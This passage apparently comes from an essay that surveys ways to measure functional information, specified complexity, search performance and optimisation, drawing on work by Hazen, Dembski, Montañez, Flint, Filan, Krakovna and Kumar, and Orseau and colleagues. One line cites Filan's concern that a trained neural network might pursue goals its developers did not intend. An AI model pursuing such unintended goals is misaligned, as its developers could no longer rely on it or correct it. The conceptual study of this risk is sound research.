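Brem points out that the proteins from the first eight rounds seem to use the attached RNA to bind ATP, so 10<sup>11</sup> proteins without RNA might not include one that works. Brem also reports the estimate as the frequency of any given biological activity, although the experiment tested only one. After mutation and further selection, the best protein bound ATP tightly and bound other nucleotides at least a thousand times more weakly. But *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* reports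 that, unlike many natural proteins, it stays folded and dissolved only when there is plenty of ATP. The 36.5 bits are the score for sticking to an ATP column under laboratory conditions. A protein that also had to fold without help would presumably be rarer.

Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues (2004), in *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures*, measured how the score rises as the task gets harder. For each of eleven RNA aptamers that bind GTP, a close relative of ATP, they determined which parts of the sequence had to stay the same for the strand to keep working. A position where only one of the four nucleotides works contributes 2 bits. On average, an aptamer that binds ten times more tightly needs about 10 more bits, equivalent to five more fixed positions, and is about 1,000 times rarer among random sequences.

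Binding strength is usually given as a dissociation constant, the concentration at which half of the binding sites are occupied, so a lower value means tighter binding. *Solution structure of an informationally complex high-affinity RNA aptamer to GTP* gives a range of 8 micromolar to 9 nanomolar for the eleven aptamers. That is almost a 900-fold difference, which should correspond to about 30 bits. The same paper compares one of the GTP aptamers with an aptamer for ATP. The GTP aptamer binds 80 times more tightly, so the rule would predict a gap of 19 bits, but the two score about 45 and 35 bits, a gap of about 10. The rule came from aptamers for a single molecule, and this comparison suggests it may not hold for others.

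Even for GTP, the figures from Carothers and colleagues are only upper limits on functional information. They measured how much information it takes to specify one structure, whereas functional information counts every sequence that binds at least as tightly, whatever its structure. They also found it hard to decide how much information to assign to the stems, where a strand folds back and pairs with itself, and tried three methods. *RNACompress* measured the complexity of the same structures by compressing them and found a similar relationship with binding strength.

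### Who chooses the function

In these experiments, the researchers chose the function before they saw any result, so their count doesn't need the deduction for naming a target that net bits include. The count applies only to that function, so an enzyme can have many bits for one reaction and practically none for another. If no sequence can perform a function, Hazen and colleagues leave its functional information undefined.

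A sand dune has no function specified in advance, and researchers have suggested different ones. Hazen and colleagues suggested ranking arrangements of sand by how much energy they dissipate when wind or water flows over them. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023), which Hazen co-wrote, suggests ranking them by how strong a disturbance the dune can withstand. The same dune could score differently under the two rankings. The paper argues that functional information is nevertheless objective, because one can specify the function and the environment objectively. The calculation is objective once somebody has chosen a function, but that doesn't tell an observer which function to choose.

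Wong and colleagues propose as a new law of nature that the functional information of a system increases if many of its configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. They intend the law to cover stars and minerals as well as life. The oldest minerals in the universe are of about twenty kinds, and Earth now has more than 5,900. A mineral's function is to persist, and arrangements of atoms that are stable in their surroundings last longer than others. Living things also persist by actively maintaining themselves. Wong and colleagues think there is selection for the ability to invent new functions, too.

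Part of the law follows from the definition. Selection keeps configurations that perform better, and fewer configurations reach a higher level of performance, so functional information rises. The law makes a substantial claim only if the observer names the function beforehand. Otherwise, the observer can take whatever lasted and say that its function was to last in that form. Wong and colleagues also say that functional information increases when more configurations become possible. But if the new configurations are all useless, an old one gains bits without working any better. Any such score rises when an observer adds bad outcomes to the list and counts all outcomes equally.

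Root-Bernstein (2024), in *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*, objected that "selection for" a function does not match how evolutionary biologists understand selection. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, called this a matter of semantics and denied that any agent has to drive nature towards a goal. Other researchers have applied selection for function to disease. *A new perspective on tumor progression* proposes that tumours succeed in the long run only if they undergo selection for function at every stage. It acknowledges that this might look like survivor bias, because doctors seldom see the tumours that fail. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* adopts the term but warns that "function" may mislead readers.

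These are hypotheses about why some things last. Testing the law would require measuring F(E) at several times for a function fixed in advance. Wong and colleagues admit that this is not currently feasible for most evolving systems, because there are too many configurations and nobody knows how well the untried ones would work. Even the simulation-based estimate in *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) covers only the sequences the researchers simulated.

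### Specified complexity

Advocates of intelligent design, who believe that an intelligent cause produced some features of living things, start from a similar count. Meyer (2011), in *Of Molecules and Straw Men*, compares the phrase "Four score and seven years ago" with gibberish of the same length. Random typing is equally likely to produce either, but only the first conveys meaning. Meyer says the first has "functional or specified information". So far, this is consistent with Hazen and colleagues, whose fire message illustrates the same difference.

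The mathematician William Dembski turned this into a test for design, which he called *specified complexity*. An event passes if it is extremely improbable by chance and also fits a pattern that can be stated independently of it. Dembski set the limit at a probability of one in 10<sup>150</sup>, or about 500 bits. Five hundred heads in a row would pass. Thirty heads in a row fit an independent pattern but are not improbable enough. A particular jumbled sequence of five hundred heads and tails is improbable enough but fits no such pattern. The second condition therefore excludes targets that an observer has defined to match the result after seeing it.

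Wesley Elsberry, a biologist, and Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist, criticised both parts of the test. The first part depends on the baseline, and they found that Dembski used two different ones. He sometimes calculated an event's probability from the process that might have caused it, and sometimes treated all possible arrangements as equally likely. The second method makes almost any long protein look extremely improbable, but it assumes that proteins assemble at random in a single step, which evolutionary biologists don't claim. A low probability under that baseline is evidence against random assembly, but not against natural selection.

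The second part depends on what the observer knows. For example, a sequence of coin tosses that encodes the digits of π can satisfy it for an observer who recognises the digits but not for one who doesn't. Dembski later changed the rule to multiply the probability by the number of patterns at least as easy to describe as the observed one. This is close to subtracting the description length, as net bits do. But the limit on false alarms holds only if the observer chooses the descriptive language before seeing the outcome, and a biologist who describes a cell structure as a "motor" has already seen the structure.

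### Why many bits do not show a mind

If we accept a baseline and a pattern, and the result scores 500 net bits, we can safely reject the baseline. To conclude that a mind produced the result, we would also have to compare a mind with the other possible causes. If natural selection and a designer would each produce the result with a probability of one in a hundred, the result doesn't change the odds between them, however many bits it scored against chance.

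Keefe and Szostak's experiment shows how selection produces bits. A protein drawn at random from the library had about a 1 in 10<sup>11</sup> chance of binding ATP at the start and a 6.2 per cent chance after eight rounds of selection. That is an improvement of 32.5 bits, or about 4 bits per round, so each round multiplied the share of successful proteins by 17 on average. Keefe and Szostak chose the function and built the column, whose chemistry sorted the proteins, but they did not design any of the successful sequences and could not have predicted them.

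An advocate of design can reply that people set up the experiment. Randy Isaac answers a similar argument about computer models of evolution in his *Rejoinder* to the engineer Robert Marks. He writes that such models need input from an intelligent source because they are human simulations of a natural process, but this doesn't imply that the process itself needs such input. In nature, reproduction takes the place of the column. Variants that leave more copies become more common without anyone testing them.

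A high score is evidence that something favoured certain outcomes over others. Natural selection, chemical affinity, breeders and engineers all do this. To tell them apart, an observer needs other evidence, such as intermediate stages or signs of planning.

### The cost of a good search

Dembski and Marks moved the argument back a step. They measure how much better a search does than a blind one by its *active information*,

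log<sub>2</sub>(q/p),

where p is the blind search's probability of success and q is the other search's. The 32.5 bits in the protein experiment are an example. Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, ask where a successful search gets this advantage. They treat the choice of search method as a search in its own right, and prove that finding a good method blindly becomes exponentially harder as the required active information increases.

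Their argument builds on the "no free lunch" theorems, which the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready made well known in 1997. All search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem of a suitable kind, and none beats random guessing. This average alone would still allow a method to do well on most problems and badly on a few. Montañez ruled this out for small targets in *The Famine of Forte* (2016).

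Imagine a million boxes, ten of which contain prizes. A search method opens boxes one after another, and its only information about the prizes may be helpful, useless or misleading. Its performance q is the probability that a box it opens contains a prize, averaged over all the boxes it opens. For blind guessing, this is p = 10/1,000,000, or one in 100,000.

The proof holds the information fixed and considers every possible placement of the ten prizes. The method then opens the same boxes with the same probabilities whichever placement is the real one. Any given box contains a prize in one placement out of 100,000, so the method's average performance over all placements is exactly one in 100,000, however clever it is. Now consider the placements for which q is at least 1/2. If these made up more than one placement in 50,000, they alone would raise the average above one in 100,000. They must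 therefore make up at most one in 50,000. The same is true for any other information the method might receive, so it holds for all combinations of placement and information together. In general,

share of problems on which a method achieves at least q ≤ p/q.

A method can gain b or more bits of active information on at most a fraction 2<sup>−b</sup> of problems. Raising the chance of success from one in 100,000 to one in two is a gain of 15.6 bits, so a method can do this on at most one problem in 50,000.

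A performance of 1/2 is a demanding standard, because every box the method opens counts towards q. A method that always finds a prize within 1,000 boxes needs a q of only 1/1,000, which under the theorem is possible for up to 1 per cent of the problems. This limit is reasonable, since somebody who opens 1,000 boxes at random finds a prize about 1 per cent of the time.

Montañez draws a further conclusion about fitness functions, which score each candidate to guide the search. If there is only one prize, a given fitness function can raise a method's performance to 1/2 for at most two possible locations of the prize, however many boxes there are. He also shows that good search strategies are just as rare when the problem is fixed and we choose the strategy at random.

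### What the theorem leaves open about evolution

The theorem gives every combination of target and information equal weight. In most combinations the information doesn't help find the target, so searches usually fail. Evolution on Earth only had to succeed in one world, with particular physical laws, and nobody has shown that this world is a random draw from all imaginable ones. Equal weighting, like any other baseline, needs to be justified before it is used to calculate how improbable a successful search is.

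Montañez also proves a more encouraging result about searches whose information depends on the target. If the prizes are equally likely to be anywhere,

q ≤ (I + 1) ÷ log<sub>2</sub>(1/p),

where I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the search's information reveals about the location of the prizes. With ten prizes in a million boxes, the denominator is 16.6, so a method can find a prize every time only if I is at least 15.6 bits. The formula sets an upper limit and does not promise that a method will reach it. With no information at all, it allows a performance of 6 per cent, although we know that the real figure is one in 100,000.

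Montañez says that a good match between a search and its problem needs an explanation, and counts as evidence against a blind match between independent mechanisms. In evolution, the target and the information that guides the search aren't independent. If the target is the set of organisms that reproduce well, the search is guided by which organisms reproduce. Montañez describes the same kind of link in ordinary optimisation, where researchers often define the target as everything that scores above some threshold on the function they are optimising.

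This link doesn't guarantee that the search will be easy. If every sequence except the target were equally useless, selection would have nothing to work on until the search hit the target by chance. Selection makes progress when partial success helps and small changes to it can help more. Experiments can test whether real molecules are like this. In Keefe and Szostak's experiment, the first ATP-binding proteins were common enough to turn up in a random library, and mutation followed by further selection raised the share that stuck to the column from 6.2 to 34 per cent.

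## Testing for convergence from many starting points

An observer who sees thirty coin tosses and then names that sequence as the target gains no net bits. But if the observer writes the sequence down and the next thirty tosses repeat it, the repeat scores 30 bits. Nothing is subtracted, because the observer named the target before those tosses. Someone who can run a system several times can therefore find its target without guessing, by taking a candidate from the first run and testing it against later ones.

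In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, defines optimisation in terms of this kind of repetition. An *optimising system* tends to move from any state in a large set, its *basin of attraction*, towards some state in a much smaller set, its target, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. Flint acknowledges that mathematicians who study systems that change over time have a very similar concept, the attractor.

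Unlike Yudkowsky's formula, Flint's definition concerns what happens across many runs and requires no ordering. It also treats whatever does the optimising and whatever it acts on as one system, so the observer doesn't have to separate them. To apply the definition, the observer starts the system in many different states, disturbs some of the runs partway through, and records where each one ends. If the runs end in a small set of states, that set is the target, and the starting states that led there belong to the basin.

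One reviewer of Flint's essay thought the condition about disturbances was redundant. A disturbance only moves the system to another state, and if that state is in the basin, the system will reach the target from there. This is correct for an observer who has tried every state in the basin. In practice nobody can try them all, and disturbances are a convenient way to reach starting points few people would think of, such as a half-built house with one wall missing.

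### A program, a valley and a building site

Flint's first example is a short program that calculates the square root of 2. It keeps an estimate x and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² is 2. Each step subtracts a thousandth of the slope, 4x(x² − 2). If the first estimate is 1, the next is 1.004, and later estimates climb towards 1.41421. If somebody overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the next one is 2.916, and later estimates fall towards the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if someone changed a central variable mid-run.

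A few runs of Flint's code show that some first estimates don't work, although he writes that any number will do.

| Starting estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | √2 |
| 3 | √2 |
| −1 | −√2 |
| 0 | stops immediately at 0 |
| 23 | the estimates swing between positive and negative, and keep growing |

Every positive start up to 15.8 leads to √2. A negative start close to zero leads to the other root, and any start beyond about 22.4 in either direction leads to neither. Someone who had never seen the code could discover the target and the edges of the basin from such runs. They would also find that the target is a tiny interval rather than a single number, because the program stops as soon as the slope is nearly zero. Estimates approaching from above stop about a billionth higher than those approaching from below.

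A ball in a valley also meets the definition. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts on the slopes and however someone pushes it on the way down. But a barrier across the slope will stop it, and so will reshaping it into a cube. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The barrier no longer affects the result, because the robot can lift the ball over it. Flint considers the ball with the robot a stronger optimising system than the ball alone, because it reaches the target despite more kinds of disturbance, but he regards the difference as one of degree.

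Flint's most elaborate example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, beds, a power supply, materials and a blueprint for a house. If an intruder removes some walls at night, the builders replace them the next day and still finish the house. The basin includes every arrangement of the materials in which the builders can still work. Scrambling all the atoms in the chamber would leave no builders and no house. Flint says an optimising system "dies" when something pushes it out of its basin.

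Flint contrasts these systems with a billiard table and a satellite. If someone moves one of the balls while they are rolling, they come to rest in a different arrangement. If someone nudges a satellite, it does not return to its old orbit. He concludes that neither is an optimising system.

Both verdicts depend on what the observer records. Every run of the billiard table ends with all the balls at rest, which is a very small part of the possible combinations of position and speed. The table passes the test if the observer records only the balls' speeds, though it fails if the observer records their positions. One reader of the essay made a similar point about the satellite. Friction with the upper atmosphere gradually brings it down, so if the target is a heap of wreckage on the ground, the satellite converges as reliably as the ball in the valley.

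### Robustness, duality and retargetability

One of the three properties Flint uses to describe optimising systems is *robustness*, which is how many features of the system someone can change, and by how much, without affecting which target it reaches. A self-driving car will still reach its destination if someone moves it to another street, but probably not if they alter critical parts of its computer's memory.

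*Duality* is how clearly a system divides into a part that does the optimising and a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides easily into the robot and the vase. A tree does not divide easily, although it grows towards its full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump. Its DNA is hard to single out as the optimising part, because each cell has its own copy, damage to a few copies makes little difference, and the DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell and the tree. One reader suggested that the optimiser in a dual system might be recognisable as the fragile part, but then gave the counterexample of a well-built AI, which could survive the loss of a server and still be the optimiser. Flint agreed that duality does not reliably indicate an AI.

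*Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it an optimising system. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase somewhere else. No comparable change will make a ball roll to a different place, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would mean altering the genes in all of its cells. A highly retargetable system probably has a stored goal, which an observer could look for inside it.

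Retargeting can distinguish between programs that converge equally well. One reader asked about a program that uses algebra to find the minimum of a function in a single step. For (x − 3)², it writes 3 into a memory cell, whatever the cell contained before. A program that always writes 3 would converge just as well. If the observer changes the function to (x − 5)², the first program writes 5 and the second still writes 3.

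### The bottle cap and the liver

Flint also wanted his definition to handle two hard cases from *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), by Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher. Filan was criticising definitions under which a system optimises a quantity if it is much higher than it would be with the system absent or behaving at random. He counted Yudkowsky's definition among them.

The first case, which Filan credits to Demski, is the bottle cap that Altair also discusses. Without the cap, the water would probably evaporate or spill, so the definition implies that the cap is optimising for water in the bottle. Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object made by someone who wanted the water to stay in. He admits the example is not entirely convincing, because Yudkowsky could answer that it is simpler to describe the cap as a rigid object.

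That answer doesn't work for the liver, which is complicated and hard to describe. If Filan's liver stopped working, he could not earn money and his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything his liver could do that would make him much richer. The liver therefore seems, by the definition, to be very good at optimising his bank balance. Filan thinks it is more accurate to say that it removes toxins and makes proteins and digestive chemicals.

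Filan concludes that a definition of optimisation should refer to the internals of the algorithm a system carries out. He wants to tell whether a program is an optimiser without running it, because the program might be a trained neural network that pursues something its developers did not intend. In a later review of his post, he stood by this view but knew of no definition that met this requirement.

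Flint keeps to a behavioural definition and gives two reasons why the capped bottle is not an optimising system. The water starts and ends in the same set of states, so the target is no smaller than the basin. And if someone moves a water molecule outside the bottle, it has no tendency to go back in.

One reader objected that the first reason depends on where Flint draws the basin. If every position of the water, inside the bottle or outside, counts as a possible start, the target is smaller than the set of starts. The second reason is then enough by itself, because water that starts outside an ordinary capped bottle stays there. The reader also imagined a cap that lets molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, all the water would end up in the bottle, so this cap would make the room an optimising system. The observer should therefore start runs from a wide range of states and use the results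 to find the basin, instead of specifying it in advance.

Flint accepts that a person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimising system, but he does not give a yes or no answer about the liver. He thinks asking whether the liver is the part that does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star is "doing the orbiting". In the discussion of Flint's essay, Filan explained that he does consider a liver an optimiser, since it keeps parts of the body's chemistry stable, and that he had only denied that it optimises income.

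Disturbances can help answer Filan's more specific question. If a toxin enters the blood, the liver removes it. If someone empties its owner's bank account, the owner may work longer hours, but the liver does nothing to restore the balance, even though both the blood chemistry and the bank balance would suffer without a liver.

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adds the opposite problem, that something can be an optimiser without making any difference to the result. He adapts a kind of thought experiment philosophers use to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. Suppose a gardener waters a plant carefully, but an automatic sprinkler would take over if the gardener stopped. Removing the gardener would not harm the plant, so the comparison does not identify the gardener as an optimiser. Flint's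 test shows that the garden as a whole keeps the plant watered, but does not separate the gardener's contribution from the sprinkler's.

### What counts as small

Flint requires the target to be small compared with the basin but doesn't say how to measure either. One reader showed that an observer could easily make the target smaller relative to the basin by adding variables that the system resets to zero at every step. Ten such variables, each with two possible values, multiply the number of starting states by 1,024 without changing the number of target states. The reader suggested using the simplest adequate description of the system, but recognised that observers might disagree about which is simplest.

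That suggestion excludes invented variables but not real ones. If a program repeatedly sets a number in memory to zero, the ratio of basin to target is 2<sup>32</sup> for a 32-bit number and 2<sup>64</sup> for a 64-bit number, although the second task is hardly more difficult than the first.

Vivek Hebbar raised another objection, asking whether a metal bar is an optimiser. However unevenly someone heats the bar, it ends up at the same temperature throughout, unless they vaporise it. The bar seems more robust than an AI, because cutting off a small piece does not stop the heat from spreading, whereas deleting a small piece of an AI's computer could disable it completely. Hebbar liked Flint's definition but thought it also needed a way to measure how interesting a target is.

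When another reader asked Flint about a galaxy with a large black hole at its centre, he agreed that the galaxy would be an optimising system and that his definition was not yet a good account of agency. *Defining optimization*, a page from Dovetail, also counts attractors as optimisers, as Altair does. Accepting these cases is consistent, but it means that passing the test is weak evidence of anything like intelligence.

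Flint might try to exclude the bar with an argument he makes about the universe. The universe is moving towards maximum disorder, by the second law of thermodynamics, but he considers it an extremely weak optimising system at best, because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are already close to maximum disorder. The target fills almost the whole basin. Similarly, nearly all the ways to distribute a given amount of heat among the atoms of a bar leave its temperature almost even.

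Hebbar replied that this depends on whether the observer counts microstates, which specify every particle, or macrostates, which specify only large-scale properties such as temperature. If the observer counts macrostates, the universe's final condition is a tiny target, perhaps a single state.

After a thorough shake, a box of 100 coins will probably contain between 40 and 60 heads, however the coins lay at the start. About 96 per cent of all possible sequences have this many heads, so the target is almost the entire space and scores 0.05 bits. But if the observer lists only the macrostates, here the number of heads, and treats each number from 0 to 100 as equally likely, the target contains 21 of the 101 possibilities and scores 2.3 bits. Hebbar prefers macrostates because they are what people care about. This may be a good reason, but it makes the target's size depend partly on the observer's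 interests.

### Patterns in the Game of Life

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to make Flint's terms exact in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). John Conway's Game of Life runs on an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Krakovna and Kumar matched some well-known patterns with Flint's examples.

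| Pattern | What it does | Flint's example | Optimising system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | stays as it is until something hits it | bottle cap | no |
| Glider | travels across the grid, and does not return to its path after a disturbance | satellite | no |
| Eater | destroys gliders that run into it and regains its shape | ball in a valley | yes |
| Mobile eater (hypothetical) | would move around and consume other patterns | ball with a robot | yes |

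In their definition, a pattern is robust for a property within a set of surroundings if the board eventually has that property when the pattern is placed in any of those surroundings. For an eater, the property can be that the eater is alone on the board, and the surroundings can be any that contain only gliders heading towards it. The pattern's basin is the largest set of surroundings within which it is robust for the property. A disturbance partway through a run can be represented by a distant glider on the starting board that arrives after the right number of steps, so it needs no separate treatment.

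A pattern seems more like an optimising system if the set of surroundings is larger and the property is more restrictive, but Krakovna and Kumar had no unit for measuring either. They considered the number of states in a set, the number of live cells in a pattern, the area of the smallest rectangle around those cells, and Kolmogorov complexity, but found no clearly correct choice.

Their definitions also suggest a conflict between robustness and retargetability. Changing the input to a computer built from patterns in the Game of Life can make it calculate something else. But the computer's surroundings can also change its input, so whatever makes it easy to retarget makes it less robust.

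Krakovna and Kumar originally included death among their examples. A reader doubted that death or disorder could be a target, because there are so many ways to be dead or disordered. They answered that they meant a single state, the empty board. They described its basin as all boards without groups of more than three live cells. This is slightly too broad, since three cells in a row survive indefinitely, but isolated single cells and pairs die at once.

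The reply makes the target small enough, but Krakovna and Kumar themselves noticed that it creates another problem. A few isolated cells far from a block also die, leaving only the block on the board. The same is true of any other finite pattern, so if the empty board is an optimising system, every finite pattern is too. Krakovna and Kumar therefore withdrew the example.

The reader did not mind if every finite pattern qualified, and proposed separating a world into parts that do not affect each other. If two planets twenty light years from Earth are about to collide, the universe converges on their collision whatever people on Earth are doing, so the collision is not evidence about people. The separation works well for the block, because distant stray cells die whether or not it is there, but gliders would keep flying for ever if the eater did not destroy them. However, this method compares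 what happens with and without the pattern, the kind of comparison Filan criticised. It can show that a pattern affects the result, but not that the pattern is optimising for it.

### Bits without an ordering

An observer can partly solve the problem of units by assigning a probability to each starting state, then measuring the narrowing from basin to target in bits. Shannon's entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a state. It is the average of −log<sub>2</sub> p over all the states, weighted by probability, where p is each state's probability.

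Suppose a system can start in any of 1,024 equally likely states and always ends in one of four, also equally likely. The uncertainty about its state falls from log<sub>2</sub> 1,024 = 10 bits to log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits, a reduction of 8 bits. This calculation doesn't require ranking the states. Yudkowsky's formula gives the same result if the four final states are the target and the starting probabilities are the baseline, since −log<sub>2</sub>(4/1,024) = 8 bits.

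The two measures differ if the system reaches some of the four states more often than others. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the remaining uncertainty is 1.75 bits and the system has removed 8.25 bits. Yudkowsky's formula still gives 8 bits, because the target still consists of the same four states.

The observer does not need to try all 1,024 starts. Suppose the first few runs suggest four final states, and then 100 new runs from randomly chosen starts all end in those four. If more than 3 per cent of starts led somewhere else, the chance of this result would be less than 5 per cent.

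Convergence can also occur without design. A machine with 1,024 states, each with a fixed, randomly chosen successor, eventually repeats a cycle of states. On average, only about 40 states belong to any cycle, so running the machine for long enough reduces uncertainty about its state by at least 4.6 bits on average. Finding 5 bits of convergence in such a machine is therefore not unusual.

### Where the lost bits go

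A machine can reduce 1,024 possible states to four only if different states lead to the same one. This happens in the Game of Life, where an empty board and a board with a single live cell are both followed by an empty board. But the basic laws of physics appear to be reversible, which means that two different states of a closed system never lead to the same state. If so, 1,024 possible complete states remain 1,024 after any length of time, and the system has removed no bits.

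For this reason, Altair recommends in *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (2022) that researchers also study grids with reversible rules. On a finite grid of this kind, every pattern eventually returns to its starting state. Altair concludes that optimisation there can only be temporary, because the system visits all the states it can reach equally often.

This causes a problem for Flint's definition, which applies to closed physical systems. For the computer, he defines a state as an arrangement of all its atoms. If he counts complete states, the target of a closed reversible system can never be smaller than its basin. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley warms the ground slightly, and the exact vibrations of the ground depend on where the ball started. So there are at least as many complete states with the ball at the bottom as there were starting states.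 One reader concluded that no closed physical system satisfies the definition.

Flint had anticipated a related worry, that every sealed system eventually runs out of power and decays. He suggested adding an outside power source to the definition or setting a time limit. A time limit deals with decay but not with reversibility, which applies from the first second. An outside power source can help, but only because the system is then no longer closed and can pass entropy to its surroundings.

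Daniel C's *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* explains how part of a reversible system can converge even though the whole cannot. Suppose a ten-digit binary number could have any of its 1,024 values, and a separate eight-digit register contains only zeros. A machine swaps the first eight digits of the number with the register. The number now begins with eight zeros and has only four possible values, so it has lost 8 bits of uncertainty. The register has gained 8 bits, because it could now contain any of 256 values. Another swap would restore the original state, so the process is reversible.

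Daniel C describes three ways to make a subsystem converge. In two of them, an agent releases entropy into the environment as waste heat or stores it in its own memory, as the machine would if the register belonged to it. The best-known example of storing it in memory is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a door between two halves of a box of gas and lets molecules through in only one direction. The gas ends up on one side, but the demon's memory has to record where the molecules came from, because otherwise two different pasts would lead to the same present. The same constraint applies to the cap that lets water molecules in but not out, so no simple material could do the cap's job without passing the entropy on.

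The third way is to use information that the agent already has. Suppose the register starts with a copy of the number's first eight digits instead of zeros. Wherever the copy contains a 1, the machine can change the matching digit of the number to zero. The number again has only four possible values, but the register has not changed, so its uncertainty has not increased. The total uncertainty was 10 bits at the start, because the copy added nothing new, and it is still 10 bits at the end.

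Like the photon of waste heat in *Measuring Optimization Power*, the register in the swapping example absorbs entropy, which is harmless only if nobody cares about its state. Someone who tests for convergence must therefore decide which variables to record. The number alone converges by 8 bits, the register alone spreads out by 8 bits, and the two together show no change.

An observer who can choose the variables after seeing the runs will often find some that converge. This is part of the unknown-target problem again, and the same precaution helps. The observer should list the variables before the runs, or choose them from early runs and test them on new ones. But choosing variables leaves much more to be discovered than choosing a target does. Someone who decides to record a ball's position and ignore the vibrations of the ground still has to run the system to find out where the ball will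 stop.

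## Inferring a goal and an ability from behaviour

Testing for convergence usually means restarting or disturbing a system, but often an observer can only watch it act and has to infer both its goal and its ability from the same behaviour. Under the standard in *Measuring Optimization Power*, supposing that the system is an optimiser with a particular goal and power has to improve predictions by enough to outweigh the evidence this supposition requires.

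Suppose the friend who drives a visitor to the airport makes many such trips, and on each of them 30 of the 59,049 routes arrive in time. Listing the turns takes 15.8 bits per trip. Once an observer has stated that the driver wants to reach the airport in time and always does, specifying one of the 30 routes takes 4.9 bits, which saves 10.9 bits per trip. If it takes 40 bits to state that there is a driver with this goal and this ability, the observer's full description is longer than the lists of turns after three trips and shorter after four. If the driver sometimes gets lost, the observer also has to state how often, and each trip saves less.

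### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. From the *design stance*, the observer assumes that it will do what it is designed to do. From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats it as a rational agent and predicts its behaviour from its beliefs and desires. In Dennett's view, we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when this helps predict its behaviour. Yudkowsky's budget measures whether it helps by comparing message lengths, and he presents it as a test for when to take the intentional stance.

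A coin that always lands heads fails the test, because the rule "always heads" already predicts every toss and assuming a goal would not shorten the description. The driver passes because no short list of turns would also cover tomorrow's trip from a different hotel, or a road that closes on the way.

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing computer, they use the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves. It can play well by reacting only to the current position, without looking ahead.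 A mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The intentional stance can therefore be the better choice even for a system that does no planning.

### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if the observer describes it by a rule linking inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if the observer describes it by a function it tries to maximise. Every system can be described in both ways, so the calculation compares how well each description predicts the observed behaviour.

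The observer first lists many possible devices and gives each a prior weight. Each device assigns a probability to the behaviour, and the weighted average of these probabilities is the device score, M<sub>d</sub>. The agent score, M<sub>g</sub>, is a similar average over possible goals. For each goal, the observer works out the best actions in every situation, then supposes that the agent takes one of them with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε. Nobody knows ε in advance, so the observer averages over all its values, which amounts to inferring the agent's ability along with its goal. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, Bayes' theorem gives

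P(agent | behaviour) = M<sub>g</sub> ÷ (M<sub>g</sub> + M<sub>d</sub>).

The test uses a small grid where an object moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon is a possible goal. The possible devices detect only the cell in front of the object and store only its last move. That gives 24 situations, and in each one a device has fixed probabilities for the four moves.

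Suppose the object makes ten moves, each the only best move towards the red balloon. Averaged over ε, these moves have a probability of 1/11, and the red balloon has a prior weight of 1/4, so the agent score is at least 1/44. If the path is a straight line, a device is in the same situation ten times and makes the same move each time. The device formula gives this a probability of 1/286, so the agent is ahead by only 6.5 to 1. If the path winds through five different situations, each occurring twice, a device needs five separate correct responses and its score falls to 1/100,000. The agent is then ahead by about 2,270 to 1, because one goal explains all the turns.

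The results below are for their own paths, converted to bits. Each number is the length of the message needed to record the moves using that kind of description, so lower is better.

| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Following the walls | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 120.5 | 103.9 |
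| Changing from one balloon to another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" describes the wall-following path much better than a desire to avoid walls does. In a second set of figures in the paper, the gap for this path is about 25 bits instead of 37, but the conclusion is the same. The roundabout path to a balloon still counts as the work of an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and the goal explains enough of the path to outweigh the detours.

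The random walk exposes a gap in the method. Guessing each of the 100 moves at random takes 200 bits, fewer than either description takes. The formula still gives a 92 per cent probability that the object is a device, because it allows only two answers. An observer should therefore check that the more probable description also takes fewer bits than random guessing.

Whether a system is classed as an agent also depends on which devices the observer considers. The devices on the grid see one cell, while the agents know the whole map. Orseau and colleagues consider allowing all computer programs as devices, with more weight on shorter ones. Every agent is then also a device, because one of the programs contains a planner and pursues the same goal. The evidence for an agent can therefore never exceed the length of that planner, however long the observer watches. They suggest penalising slow programs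 as well. That could make everything look like an agent, because the scheme doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so they propose doubling the penalty for specifying an agent's goal. This correction may be sensible, but it means that the observer partly sets the odds that a system is classed as an agent.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

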